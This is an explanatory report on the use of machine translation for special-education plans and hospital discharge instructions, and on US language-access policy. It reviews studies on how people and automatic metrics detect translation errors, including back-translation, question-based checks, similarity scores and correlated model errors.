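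Parents who do get a translation may wait months. Aurora Flores, whose son has Down syndrome and autism and attends school in Long Beach, told EdSource (in a report republished by LAist) that she had sometimes waited six or seven months for documents in Spanish. Sara Gomez, whose 4-year-old has autism, waited three or four months for the child's translated plan and had heard of parents waiting up to a year. Flores said her son suffers most from the delay, because she takes longer to approve new services. A translation that arrives after seven months can be useful for only five months of a one-year plan.

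These accounts come from parents and don't establish how long a typical family waits. But officials in the same report confirm that the waits come from a shortage of qualified translators. A Long Beach spokesperson said it is hard to find people who know both languages and have a strong grasp of educational terms. Ventura County's education office has two Spanish translators on staff and sends languages such as Farsi and Mixteco, an Indigenous language of southern Mexico, to outside agencies.

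California lawmakers considered a 30-day deadline for translating IEPs, but the bill stalled. The law they eventually passed requires only a standard IEP template in the ten most common languages after English, available online by January 1, 2027. This should save translators some work on headings and categories of service. It will help less with IEPs than checked templates could with discharge instructions, because parents most need to read the text about their own child.

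### What schools use now

Schools have used machine translation for ordinary messages for years. Education Week (2023) reported that 10 of the 20 largest American school districts worked with TalkingPoints, a non-profit whose messaging service combined AI with human translators and covered 145 languages. The Star Tribune described Minnesota schools using AI to text parents in languages including Arabic and Tigrinya. A user there called it "empowering" and said it made communication with families more equitable.

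Schools also use machines to translate live conversations. Charlotte County in Florida began using a two-screen AI translation device in meetings with parents in 2023 (EdTech Magazine, 2025). The district had roughly 100 pupils learning English in 2001 and more than 800 by 2025. *Schools Turn to AI Translation Tools to Support English Learners* (Coffey, 2025) describes a Virginia district that owns four pairs of translating glasses and uses them mostly when parents enrol a child. About 130 of its 6,700 pupils are learning English, and they speak 13 native languages, so a full-time interpreter for each language would have very little to do.

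KQED's *Creating a welcoming environment for linguistically diverse families* describes a California special education teacher who tries to put every IEP through Google Translate because the district's translation can take up to two weeks. This helps the family by giving them something to read while the plan is new. But if nobody checks the translation, the school is relying on a machine for the document in which an error could do the most lasting damage.

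The risk varies widely between these uses. A parent who receives the wrong date for a class picnic will find out on the day. In a conversation, people can often see that something has gone wrong. Madison Weidner, a first-grade teacher in New York who uses handheld translators with her pupils, told Coffey that a child will look back at her in confusion, and that this happens "a lot more often than I'd like". Her experience doesn't apply directly to parents' meetings, because the devices struggle with quiet speakers and translation systems have had little training on children's voices. It applies even less to documents, because a parent reading a mistranslation at home has no teacher there to notice her confusion.

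### No error rate to argue from

None of these reports gives an error rate for translated school documents. None compares families who had a translation tool with similar families who did not, so they can't show whether the tools helped children get services sooner or led parents to challenge more decisions. *Can Schools Trust AI to Translate for Non-English-Speaking Parents?* (Klein, September 2026) still listed accuracy and privacy as challenges.

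A district therefore needs better evidence than a lack of complaints to call its tool safe, since we would expect no complaints either if the tool worked well or if parents couldn't see its mistakes. Critics also need better evidence. The long waits in California are a reason for faster translation of some kind, and we can't tell from Weidner's confused pupils how often a machine gets an IEP wrong.

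The medical studies offer a rough guide, because IEPs are also full of specialist terms. "Least restrictive environment", for instance, means that a disabled child should learn alongside other children as far as possible, which is hard to guess from the words. In the Seattle hospital study, machine translation had about as many errors per section as professional translation in Spanish, but did very badly in Somali. A similar gap between languages seems likely in schools, but the percentages could be quite different, especially with newer models.

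Longer documents are more likely to contain a serious error, as with discharge instructions. If the Romanian family's 27-page report had 20 sentences a page, a system that made a serious error in one sentence in 1,000 would put at least one into about 42% of such reports, assuming errors occur independently.

For common languages, districts could measure the real rate with a blind comparison like the one in Seattle, because they already have old IEPs in English with professional translations. Bilingual special education staff could mark the translations, looking especially for wrong services, quantities, dates and placements. Districts would first have to remove names or use a secure system, since IEPs contain children's diagnoses.

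### What changed in federal policy in 2025

The U.S. Department of Justice and U.S. Department of Education (2015) sent schools a letter about English learners and their parents. It said schools must communicate certain matters in a language parents understand, including IEP meetings, report cards and disciplinary policies. In a footnote, the departments cautioned against web-based automated translation. They allowed it only if the result accurately conveyed the original's meaning, including technical vocabulary, and said a school would need a qualified person to review and edit it. They also warned that uploading documents could compromise pupils' confidentiality.

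Human help had to meet a standard too. The departments had found schools breaking the rules by relying on pupils, siblings, friends or untrained staff, and they pointed out that a bilingual employee is not necessarily competent to translate documents. Public Consulting Group's *Translations and IEPs Brief* (2025) quotes a 2016 letter in which the Department of Education said that IEPs must be accessible to parents but that schools need not translate them into every language in the district. The letter gave timely and complete oral interpretation as one alternative.

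The government has withdrawn the 2015 letter. *Trump Admin. Quietly Rescinds Guidance on English Learners’ Rights* (Najarro, 2025) reports that advocates noticed the withdrawal in the week of August 11, 2025. An Education Department spokesperson told Chalkbeat that the letter was "not aligned with Administration priorities" (*Trump administration rolls back pivotal guidance about educational rights of English learners*, 2025). The withdrawal did not change the laws that the letter explained. But schools lost the letter's footnote, while hospitals still have the review requirement under Section 1557.

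A wider change had begun in March 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14,224, which made English the official language of the United States. It revoked an order from 2000 that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo that Attorney General Pam Bondi sent to all federal agencies on July 14, 2025, sets out what should follow:

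- The Justice Department would rescind its earlier guidance on language access for organisations that receive federal money.
- It would suspend its language access website, LEP.gov, and publish new draft guidance within 180 days, which meant by January 2026.
- Other agencies should consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money.
- When agencies do translate essential information, they should do so accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative.

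The memo does not require a qualified person to check the machine's output. Bondi asked for accuracy but did not explain how an agency would know whether its translations were accurate. The advice on AI is for federal agencies communicating with the public, so it neither tells school districts to use machine translation nor allows them to skip review. Najarro (2025) reported in *Federal Push for English-Only Services Worries Educators, Advocates* that education experts saw no immediate effect on schools.

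The memo's legal argument may matter more to schools than its advice on AI. Bondi argues that Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits only intentional discrimination, so a school that fails to translate would violate it only if the school meant to discriminate by national origin. In the 2015 letter, meaningful communication with parents was a duty under civil rights law, whatever the school intended.

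The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, which the memo doesn't mention, also protects parents of disabled children. Under the act, The Hechinger Report explains, schools "must take whatever action is necessary" for these parents to take part in planning their child's education, including arranging interpretation and translation. The case for translating an IEP is therefore stronger than for a report card. In February 2026, Disability Rights Wisconsin was still telling parents in its *FAQ* (2026) that schools must communicate with them about IEP meetings and paperwork in a language they understand.

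Copying the federal note about English into an IEP would be risky for parents. If the translation listed two sessions a week and the English version listed one, the note would settle the disagreement in the school's favour. The parent would bear the consequences of an error she had no way to find.

### Rules in Washington and Illinois

Some states have their own rules requiring human review. In Washington, *Interpretation and Translation*, a page from the state education office (OSPI), allows schools to use tools such as Google Translate only if the translation is accurate and a qualified person reviews and edits it. The wording closely follows the 2015 footnote, although the page also notes that the federal letter has been withdrawn. Schools in Washington may not ask children to interpret for their parents.

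Illinois has more detailed rules for special education. Its administrative code (Illinois General Assembly, *Language of Notifications*) requires written translation of key documents into the state's ten most common languages after English. The entries about the individual child must be translated as well as the form itself. Schools must make all reasonable efforts to provide the translated IEP within seven school days of the meeting. The Illinois State Board of Education says a school may use an automated tool if a qualified person reviews and edits the result. It also says the translator must certify every translation as accurate to the best of their knowledge.

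Machine drafts are a good way to meet a seven-day target when review is compulsory. But the guarantee of a full written plan covers only the ten listed languages. In 2023 the state had IEP templates in Gujarati, Urdu and Vietnamese, among others, but none in Somali or Tigrinya. Families who speak those two languages would have the most reason to fear an unchecked machine translation.

Neither state's monitoring is likely to catch a mistranslation that sounds fluent. Washington districts must invite feedback on language services from people who attend certain interpreted meetings. A parent can report that she couldn't follow the interpreter, but not an error she didn't recognise. Illinois districts must report how many parents needed a translated IEP, how many received one and how many school days it took. They don't have to report how many translations contained errors or how many corrections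 reviewers made. A school that broke the review rule and handed over a raw machine translation on the day of the meeting would still do very well on the reported measures.

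## Can someone who does not read the language spot a bad translation?

People who do not read a language can sometimes spot a bad translation with help. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to judge Spanish translations. On their own, they recognised 51% of the bad ones. With the best of four aids they recognised 69%, so they would still have shared nearly a third.

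### What the sender and the recipient can see

The sender of a translation, like the doctor with the Tigrinya printout, knows what it should mean but cannot read it, while the recipient can read only the translation. They therefore have different clues that a translation is bad, and any of these clues can mislead.

| Clue | Who can use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent wording | Recipient | A wrong dose can read as smoothly as the right one |
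| Back-translation | Sender | The return trip can repair an error or add one |
| Quality score | Either | A good overall score can hide one dangerous word |
| Answers to questions about the text | Mainly the sender | Errors stay hidden if no question touches them |

A doctor who can't read Tigrinya can't judge whether a translation into it is fluent. The patient can, but fluency is weak evidence of accuracy. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that fluent output can make a translation seem more reliable than it is. Language models make this worse because they nearly always write smoothly. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI translations that favoured easy reading with versions that researchers had revised to keep more of the original. The 306 participants saw the source text beside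 the translation. They rated the revised versions higher for simple stories, but rated the two about equally for dense literary and philosophical prose, even though the revised versions kept more of the content.

Some senders use machine translation only for languages they partly know, so that they can check the result. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 American clinicians for *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*. One surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish because they could tell whether the Spanish was right. A family doctor had used it for rarer languages, which the doctor could not check in this way, "out of sheer desperation" when no interpreter was available at six in the morning.

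Other people test a translator on input they already understand. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) describes users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, trying its translation feature on symbolic inputs. If the feature translates these correctly, users may expect it to do as well with everyday language, which is a different task.

### An experiment with 65 physicians

Before 2023, researchers mostly tested quality scores by checking whether they agreed with human ratings. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the scores helped doctors make a decision. The researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and gave them 28 sentences from six real emergency discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese version of each. They favoured complex sentences and words with several meanings, so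 errors were more common than in ordinary notes.

Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how much clinical risk it carried. They found 15 adequate and 13 inadequate. Nine carried at least a moderate risk.

The participants first decided, without any aid, whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same 28 sentences again with one of two aids, which the researchers assigned at random:

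- Thirty-five physicians saw a back-translation, which Google Translate had made from its own Chinese output.
- Thirty saw a quality label from COMET-QE, a quality estimation model. Such a model learns from human ratings of past translations and predicts a rating for a new one. The researchers converted its scores into three labels: the meaning was consistent with the source, mostly retained, or only partly preserved.

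The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy:

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (± c/5)

Here *S* is the number of sentences and *c* is the physician's confidence. The sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. A confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. Multiplied by 100, the score runs from −100 to 100. A physician who always chose confidence 3 and judged 60% of the sentences correctly would score (0.6 − 0.4) × 3/5 = 0.12, or 12 on this scale.

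The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels. With back-translation, it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance. Both groups saw the same sentences twice, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement with quality labels. But 19.6 is still a low score. Someone who always chose confidence 3 would reach it by being right about 66% of the time.

Back-translation looked much better on the sentences that could hurt someone. The table gives the share of physicians who decided correctly on each of seven sentences that the paper reports individually.

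| Instruction, shortened | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of epilepsy and three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response made you faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Do not drink or drive on this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
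| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality labels explain much of the difference. Of the nine risky translations, COMET-QE labeled two as consistent with the source and five as retaining most of the meaning. Only two got the lowest label, so a physician who trusted the labels would have had little reason to withhold the other seven.

Back-translation nevertheless failed to raise the overall score, because the physicians who used it did worse on the adequate translations. The score treats withholding a good translation and handing over a bad one as equal mistakes, but in a hospital one can do much more harm than the other. Participants were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions aloud, so a patient who got no Chinese page would still have heard the advice. With no interpreter, withholding a good translation would do more harm.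 Even so, for a list of drugs and doses, the 94% seems more important than the overall score.

The physicians themselves preferred the quality labels. Those who had the labels rated their confidence in using the aid at work at 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.6 for those who had back-translation. Seeing so many strange back-translations may have lowered the second group's trust in Google Translate, which would have been reasonable.

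The experiment covered only one language pair and an older version of Google Translate. Its participants were physicians who volunteered and were easy for the researchers to reach, and it included no patients. But it shows that an aid can improve decisions on average while leaving people worse at noticing the most dangerous errors.

### How back-translation repairs errors and adds them

Back-translation works when the second translation is accurate. With the kidney medicine error from the 2019 study, an accurate back-translation would show the doctor "keep taking" where she had written "hold", so she could see the problem. But a translation system produces likely wording, which is often what the doctor originally wrote. The back-translation can therefore show her the correct instruction while the patient's copy is still wrong.

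The opposite happens when the Chinese translation is right but the translation back into English is wrong. The doctor sees an error that the patient would never have seen, and may withhold a good translation. She can't tell from the English alone which of the two translations caused the error.

In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) measured these effects in manuals for farm machinery. The study planted 5,332 errors, one per passage, in existing translations in 24 languages. A small language model, instructed not to correct or improve anything, translated each passage back into English. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test. The table shows how often the planted error was still visible in the English.

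| Planted error | Visible before training | Visible after training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% |
| Changed number | 97% | 93% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% |
| Missing "not" | 85% | 66% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70% | 60% |

In one Estonian passage, Oksanen had changed an instruction so that operators "should" collect used oil. The trained model translated this as "must", the word in the original manual. It had learned from thousands of examples that English instructions in these manuals use "must", so it restored the word whether or not the Estonian contained it. Such repairs were more common in passages that resembled the training manuals, but also occurred in new text.

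The training raised a standard automatic translation-quality score from 80.0 to 84.9, but a buyer relying on that score would have chosen the model that hid more errors. Hospitals face a similar temptation because discharge notes reuse so much template text. A hospital that customises a translator on its own past documents, as Seattle Children's did for Vietnamese, shouldn't assume the customised model also suits back-translation.

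False alarms were common too. Before training, the comparison flagged 26% of 432 harmless edits, such as a decimal comma in place of a point. Sometimes the model garbled the whole sentence, so a reader could not tell what the translation meant. The model was tiny by current standards, and a stronger one would probably garble less, but it might also be better at inferring the intended meaning and therefore at repairing errors.

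Some checks need neither a second translation nor any knowledge of the language. In Oksanen's test, a simple program that compared numbers and units caught every error planted in them, though it also flagged many harmless differences in format. A doctor can do part of this by eye if the translation uses familiar digits. She would notice 50 mg in place of 500 mg, but not a wrong interval written out in words, such as "every two days".

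Back-translation can also help to decide which pages a scarce expert should see. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 passages translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Reviewing the 20% whose back-translations differed most from the original would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. A simpler score that did not use back-translation caught 71.0%, and combining the two caught 72.5%. (Researchers also use round trips to score whole systems, as *M-GATE* (2026) does, but that is a separate use.)

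### Asking both texts the same questions

Comparing two long English texts is tedious, and a busy reader can easily miss a changed word. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, present a tool that breaks the comparison into questions. It works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the short facts in the English sentence, and a second program discards any that contradict it.
2. Another language model writes questions about those facts.
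3. That model answers the questions using the original English.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the same questions using that version.
5. The tool compares each pair of answers.

Suppose the original is "Take one tablet twice a day. Do not take it with milk," and the translation contains two errors. The sender might see this:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
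|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should I take each time? | One | One |
| How often should I take them? | Twice a day | Every two days |
| What is the advice about milk? | Do not take with milk | Take with milk |

Two mismatches tell the sender where to look and what a patient might do wrong, which a single quality score cannot.

AskQE can also produce a score by averaging the similarity of the answers:

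AskQE score = (1/N) × Σ similarity(answer from original, answer from back-translation)

*N* is the number of questions. One version measures similarity by the words that the two answers share, from 0 if they share none to 1 if they are identical. Gao's warning about a missing "not" applies here too, because the two answers about milk would get a similarity of 0.75 even though they are opposites.

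On real translation errors in biomedical texts, the average score was 0.736 when the worst error was trivial and 0.688 when it was critical. Critical errors scored lower, as they should, but the gap is too small for users to judge much about how serious an error is from a single sentence's score. Showing users the answers is therefore safer than showing them the score.

Ki and colleagues also simulated decisions to accept or reject each translation, without human participants. Decisions based on AskQE agreed with the experts' annotations 75.75% of the time. A score that simply compared the original with the back-translation reached 68.85%, and one leading quality estimation model reached 63.77%. Agreement also depended heavily on the cutoff. It fell to 42% when the tool rejected translations after only a couple of mismatched answers, presumably because harmless changes in wording can also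 change an answer.

AskQE inherits the weakness of back-translation. It assumed that a good system would rarely hide errors and would at worst make users too cautious. Oksanen's results make that assumption look optimistic, at least for some models. If a translation changes "twice a day" to "every two days" and the back-translation changes it back, both answers will match despite the error. The tool also had difficulty detecting changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small", which could matter in a warning about swelling or bleeding.

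### Four aids compared

The sharing experiment tested such aids on people. Ki and colleagues recruited 73 Americans and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant imagined having a Spanish-speaking neighbour who needed official COVID-19 guidance, and judged 20 translated sentences that five bilingual annotators had helped to select. Ten were safe to share, and ten needed a bilingual person's review first. Most of the errors in the second group were deliberate changes of meaning.

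Participants judged each sentence alone, then again with one of four aids:

- Error highlights marked suspicious words in the Spanish.
- An AI explanation described the translation's quality in one or two sentences of English.
- A back-translation showed the Spanish turned back into English.
- A question-and-answer table came from AskQE.

| Aid | Good translations accepted | Bad translations recognised | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
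|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 51% | Not applicable |
| Error highlights | 75% | 55% | 10.0% |
| AI explanation | 71% | 68% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 81% | 62% | 7.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 85% | 69% | 7.8% |

Highlights helped least because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. The AI explanations helped participants catch nearly as many bad translations as the tables did, but they also led more people to abandon correct decisions. One participant valued the explanations because they "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." But someone who takes the answer on trust can't notice when the explanation is wrong.

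The table's lead over back-translation is uncertain. Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the table and 71.6% with back-translation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The people who got the table had also done better before they saw it, and both groups improved by about 11 percentage points.

Half the sentences in the experiment were bad, which is unlike most real use. Suppose a hospital tool produces 1,000 translated sentences, of which 100 are bad, and staff perform as these participants did with the table. They would catch 69 of the bad sentences and pass 31 on to patients. They would also hold back about 137 of the 900 good ones. Bad sentences would fall from 10% to about 4% of those patients received, but two thirds of the sentences held back would have been fine.

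Real staff might do worse, because people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare. They would also be checking longer texts. If a page had several bad sentences, they would have more chances both to notice a problem and to miss one.

Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether a translation aid is working. Oksanen cites a study of 52 users in which back-translation made people more confident without improving their translations. Mehandru and colleagues describe the task in that line of research as booking a hotel room in a language the user didn't speak. If a hospital surveyed its staff about such a feature, they might report feeling safer, but the survey wouldn't show whether patients were safer.

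### What the recipient can notice

All these experiments put people in the sender's position. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation would not suit recipients. The woman with the Tigrinya printout would get a page of English, which she couldn't read.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied recipients of translations at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. They analysed answers from 452 visitors who were asked to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. The first and last translations were correct. The middle two shared one kind of error, which was either clumsy English, a change of meaning that did not affect the choice, or a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

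In one message, the Spanish speaker said they had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The English translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The correct picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the incorrect one showed a wall of handwritten notes.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice either kind of error, although other English speakers had spotted the clumsy wording in earlier checks. Misleading errors made visitors without good Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but the type of error had no clear effect on how confident they felt.

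Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, so a larger study might find that such people notice some clumsy wording. Patients might also read more carefully than museum visitors, because a wrong dose is a bigger worry than a lost item. But Xiao and colleagues' explanation would apply in a hospital too. Many visitors relied on the translation because they could not assess it and had nothing else to use, not because they felt sure it was right. Warning such people to be careful would not help much unless they could act on the warning.

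After each choice, the researchers told visitors whether they had picked the right picture. Visitors who saw misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, and slightly less willing to use the translator again, than those who saw harmless changes of meaning. A patient who follows a wrong instruction may never get that feedback.

The sender can get better information by finding out what the recipient understood. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with speech translation. English speakers recorded requests, such as describing symptoms at a pharmacy, and one of four systems translated them into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers then answered up to ten questions about the translation, and a bilingual person marked their answers.

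The English speakers rated how usable the translation was, first with only the Portuguese text and then after seeing the bilingual person's assessment. Across 1,738 exchanges, every group gave lower ratings the second time. Ratings fell from 4.06 to 3.87 out of 5 among White American speakers, from 3.68 to 3.48 among Black American speakers, and from 3.76 to 3.35 among Hindi speakers using English. In the end, participants rated only about half the exchanges as usable. Their first ratings had been too generous, particularly among the Hindi speakers, who also received worse translations.

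This method needs a bilingual person, whom the doctor at night doesn't have. Clinicians have a simpler version called teach-back, in which the patient explains the instructions back, as Taira and colleagues recommend. The clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed often used it with patients who did not share their language. With a human interpreter, it tests both the translation and the patient's understanding. With a machine, the patient's reply must also be translated, which can hide a misunderstanding just as back-translation can hide an error. For some instructions, the patient could show the doctor instead, by counting out the tablets she plans to take and pointing to the times on a clock.

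## Can error rates be estimated without a competent human judge?

Error rates can be only partly estimated without a competent human judge. Automatic checks can rank translation systems and find some of their errors. But estimating the rate of harmful errors from the results requires either trusted answers or an assumption that cannot be tested with the data, usually that the checks don't all miss the same errors.

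The March 2026 study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far to evaluate translations without bilingual judges. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2) translated 22 leaflets, half about vaccines and half about cancer. The researchers used only software to assess the 702 completed translations.

### Five checks without a bilingual reader

Most of the checks use LaBSE, a model that converts a text in any of many languages into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two texts, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

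similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Two texts with identical lists score 1. In the study, scores above 0.90 counted as high preservation of meaning, and a difference of 0.05 counted as meaningful.

| Check | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | The original English and the same model's translation back into English | 0.921 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 0.987 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
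| Professional translations | The machine's version and a professional's | 0.879 for high-resource languages, 0.837 for low-resource ones (on a different score, COMET) |
| Back-translation by another model | The original English and a different model's translation back | 0.949, against 0.950 with the same model |
| Agreement between models | Different models' translations of the same leaflet | 0.946 |
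| Retained English terms | The share of English medical terms left untranslated, and its link with similarity | 68% in Tagalog, 24% in Haitian Creole; no link in the two combined |

Comparison with human work casts doubt on the high back-translation scores. The researchers also had the models back-translate existing professional translations. When Claude did this, the professionals' translations scored 0.942 and its own scored 0.987. Claude may have translated better than the professionals, but it's more likely that the score partly rewards literal wording, which is easier to reverse. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, also found that automatic scores tend to favour literal translations.

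Only the comparison with professional translations uses a reference standard, and it showed a clear gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap could mean that the low-resource translations were worse or that COMET, the score used, is less reliable in those languages, and a bilingual reader could check which is true.

Using a different model for the back-translation addresses the concern that a model will correct its own mistakes. The scores hardly changed, so models gained little advantage from back-translating their own work. But a different model can correct the same mistakes, because it has also learned what medical leaflets usually say. When Ki and colleagues planted errors in translations, 87% to 90% were still identifiable after back-translation, so roughly one in ten could no longer be detected.

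The last check was whether Tagalog scored well merely because so much of the text was still in English. Across Tagalog and Haitian Creole together, the correlation between retained English and similarity was close to zero (+0.018), but this combines a negative correlation in Haitian Creole (−0.380) with a positive one in Tagalog (+0.189, p = 0.079). The concern is therefore stronger for Tagalog, which prompted the check, than for Haitian Creole.

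### How a lost "not" disappears in an average

Suppose software scores each sentence of a translated 50-sentence leaflet and averages the results. Forty-nine sentences score 0.95, and one, whose translation omits the word "not", scores 0.85. The omission lowers the average from 0.950 to 0.948. That drop is one twenty-fifth of the difference the study called meaningful, but the missing word may lead a patient to take a medicine she should avoid.

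The faulty sentence might not even score lower. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a model similar to LaBSE. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. In a small test of biomedical sentences, *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) also found that pairs differing by a negation or an opposite scored higher on average than pairs that experts considered very similar in meaning.

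Such models can learn to notice negation. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) compared 60 of them and found that those trained to recognise contradictions were very sensitive to it. LaBSE was trained on pairs of translations instead, and *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020) suggests that this may have made it good at recognising equivalent sentences but poor at judging how far two meanings overlap. Anyaegbuna and colleagues accept that scores of this kind may miss an invented dose or a "take" that has become "do not take".

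Long documents add another problem, because LaBSE processes only a limited amount of text at once. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) dealt with this by also scoring long texts in 250-word pieces. Anyaegbuna and colleagues don't explain how they handled whole leaflets. If LaBSE processed only the beginning of each one, a wrong dose near the end could not have affected the score. One of their controls fits this possibility: when they shuffled the sentences of English documents without changing any of them, similarity to the originals fell to 0.81. LaBSE may instead be sensitive to sentence order, but rerunning the test in pieces would show which explanation is right.

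COMET has different weaknesses. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) planted errors in translations and checked which scores fell. Versions of COMET detected missing subjects and objects but not wrong word choices. None of the scores reliably detected a wrong tense. In the study of Amharic and Tigrinya, that kind of error turned a past transfusion into a future one.

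An average over many documents can also hide a few severe failures. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had specialists mark 60 English translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Translations of his ordinary prose averaged 95.2 out of 100, while those of ten passages from a book of drug recipes averaged 79.9. The models did nearly as well on eight of the ten passages as on the ordinary prose but failed catastrophically on the other two, which must have averaged about 35 or less.

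Those two passages were full of rare terms, and the rarity of the terms predicted failure (r = −0.97). Without a bilingual reader, a hospital could count the rare words in each English note and send the notes with the most to a translator first. The method would need testing on translation out of English, since the Galen study translated into English. It also wouldn't catch a missing "not", because "not" is a very common word.

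### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

Anyaegbuna and colleagues found average similarities of 0.952 for low-resource languages and 0.948 for high-resource ones. They reported no significant difference because the p-value of 0.066 was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They warn that this is not equivalence, but they also write of "equivalent performance" for Haitian Creole.

A small study can easily miss a large difference in error rates. Suppose a machine makes harmful errors in 2% of Spanish sentences and 6% of Tagalog ones. A researcher who tests 50 sentences in each language would expect to find one harmful error in Spanish and three in Tagalog, a gap that could be due to chance. The study would probably report no significant difference, although Tagalog speakers face three times the risk. To show equivalence, the researcher needs to set the largest acceptable difference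 in advance, as in a non-inferiority test, and collect enough data to rule out anything bigger.

The study might well pass such a test on similarity. If its translations count as independent, the published averages and spreads put the low-resource score between about 0.006 lower and 0.014 higher than the high-resource one, well within 0.05. The true range is less certain, because the same 22 leaflets appear in every language. But nobody has established what a difference of 0.05 means for patients, and two languages with equivalent similarity scores could have very different rates of harmful errors.

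A harder test with stricter marking did find a gap between languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sent 200 difficult English texts through other languages and back, then had a language model mark the errors. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 when the texts passed through high-resource languages, but below 50 through low-resource ones. The medical study may therefore have missed a gap because its leaflets were easy and its similarity scoring was lenient, although the two studies did not test all the same models.

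Skorobogat and colleagues also make a good case for using back-translation to rank systems. Their scores put six versions of open models in nearly the same order as users did (a correlation of 0.94), at least in seven widely spoken languages. In earlier research reviewed by Oksanen, round-trip scores likewise agreed well with human ratings of whole systems, but they agreed poorly with ratings of single sentences. A hospital could reasonably use such scores to choose between two products, but a ranking would not show whether the better one is safe.

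In the 2024 comparison by Brewster's team, ChatGPT-4's error rate for Haitian Creole was nearly three times that of professionals. The late-2025 models scored 0.955 for similarity on LaBSE. They are probably better, but we can't calculate the improvement from these figures because one comes from human judgement and the other from software. Scoring the 2024 translations with LaBSE would help. If they also scored about 0.95, the new score would not be evidence of improvement.

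Anyaegbuna and colleagues think their results support using machine-translated standard leaflets in urgent cases. They quote federal guidance from October 2024 that allows this when human review is not yet feasible, if a qualified translator checks the text "as soon as practicable". But they say their data cannot justify relaxing human review of critical documents.

### When several models agree

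Agreement between the four models seems to offer separate evidence, because it involves no back-translation, but it cannot reveal an error that all four make. Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that if one model were systematically wrong, its translations would diverge from the others, which is true when only that model makes the error.

Models share errors more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on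 average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of models provides. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were judging pairs of AI responses, had a correlation of 0.56. They were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the four medical translators were equally correlated, their agreement would be worth about 1.5 independent opinions.

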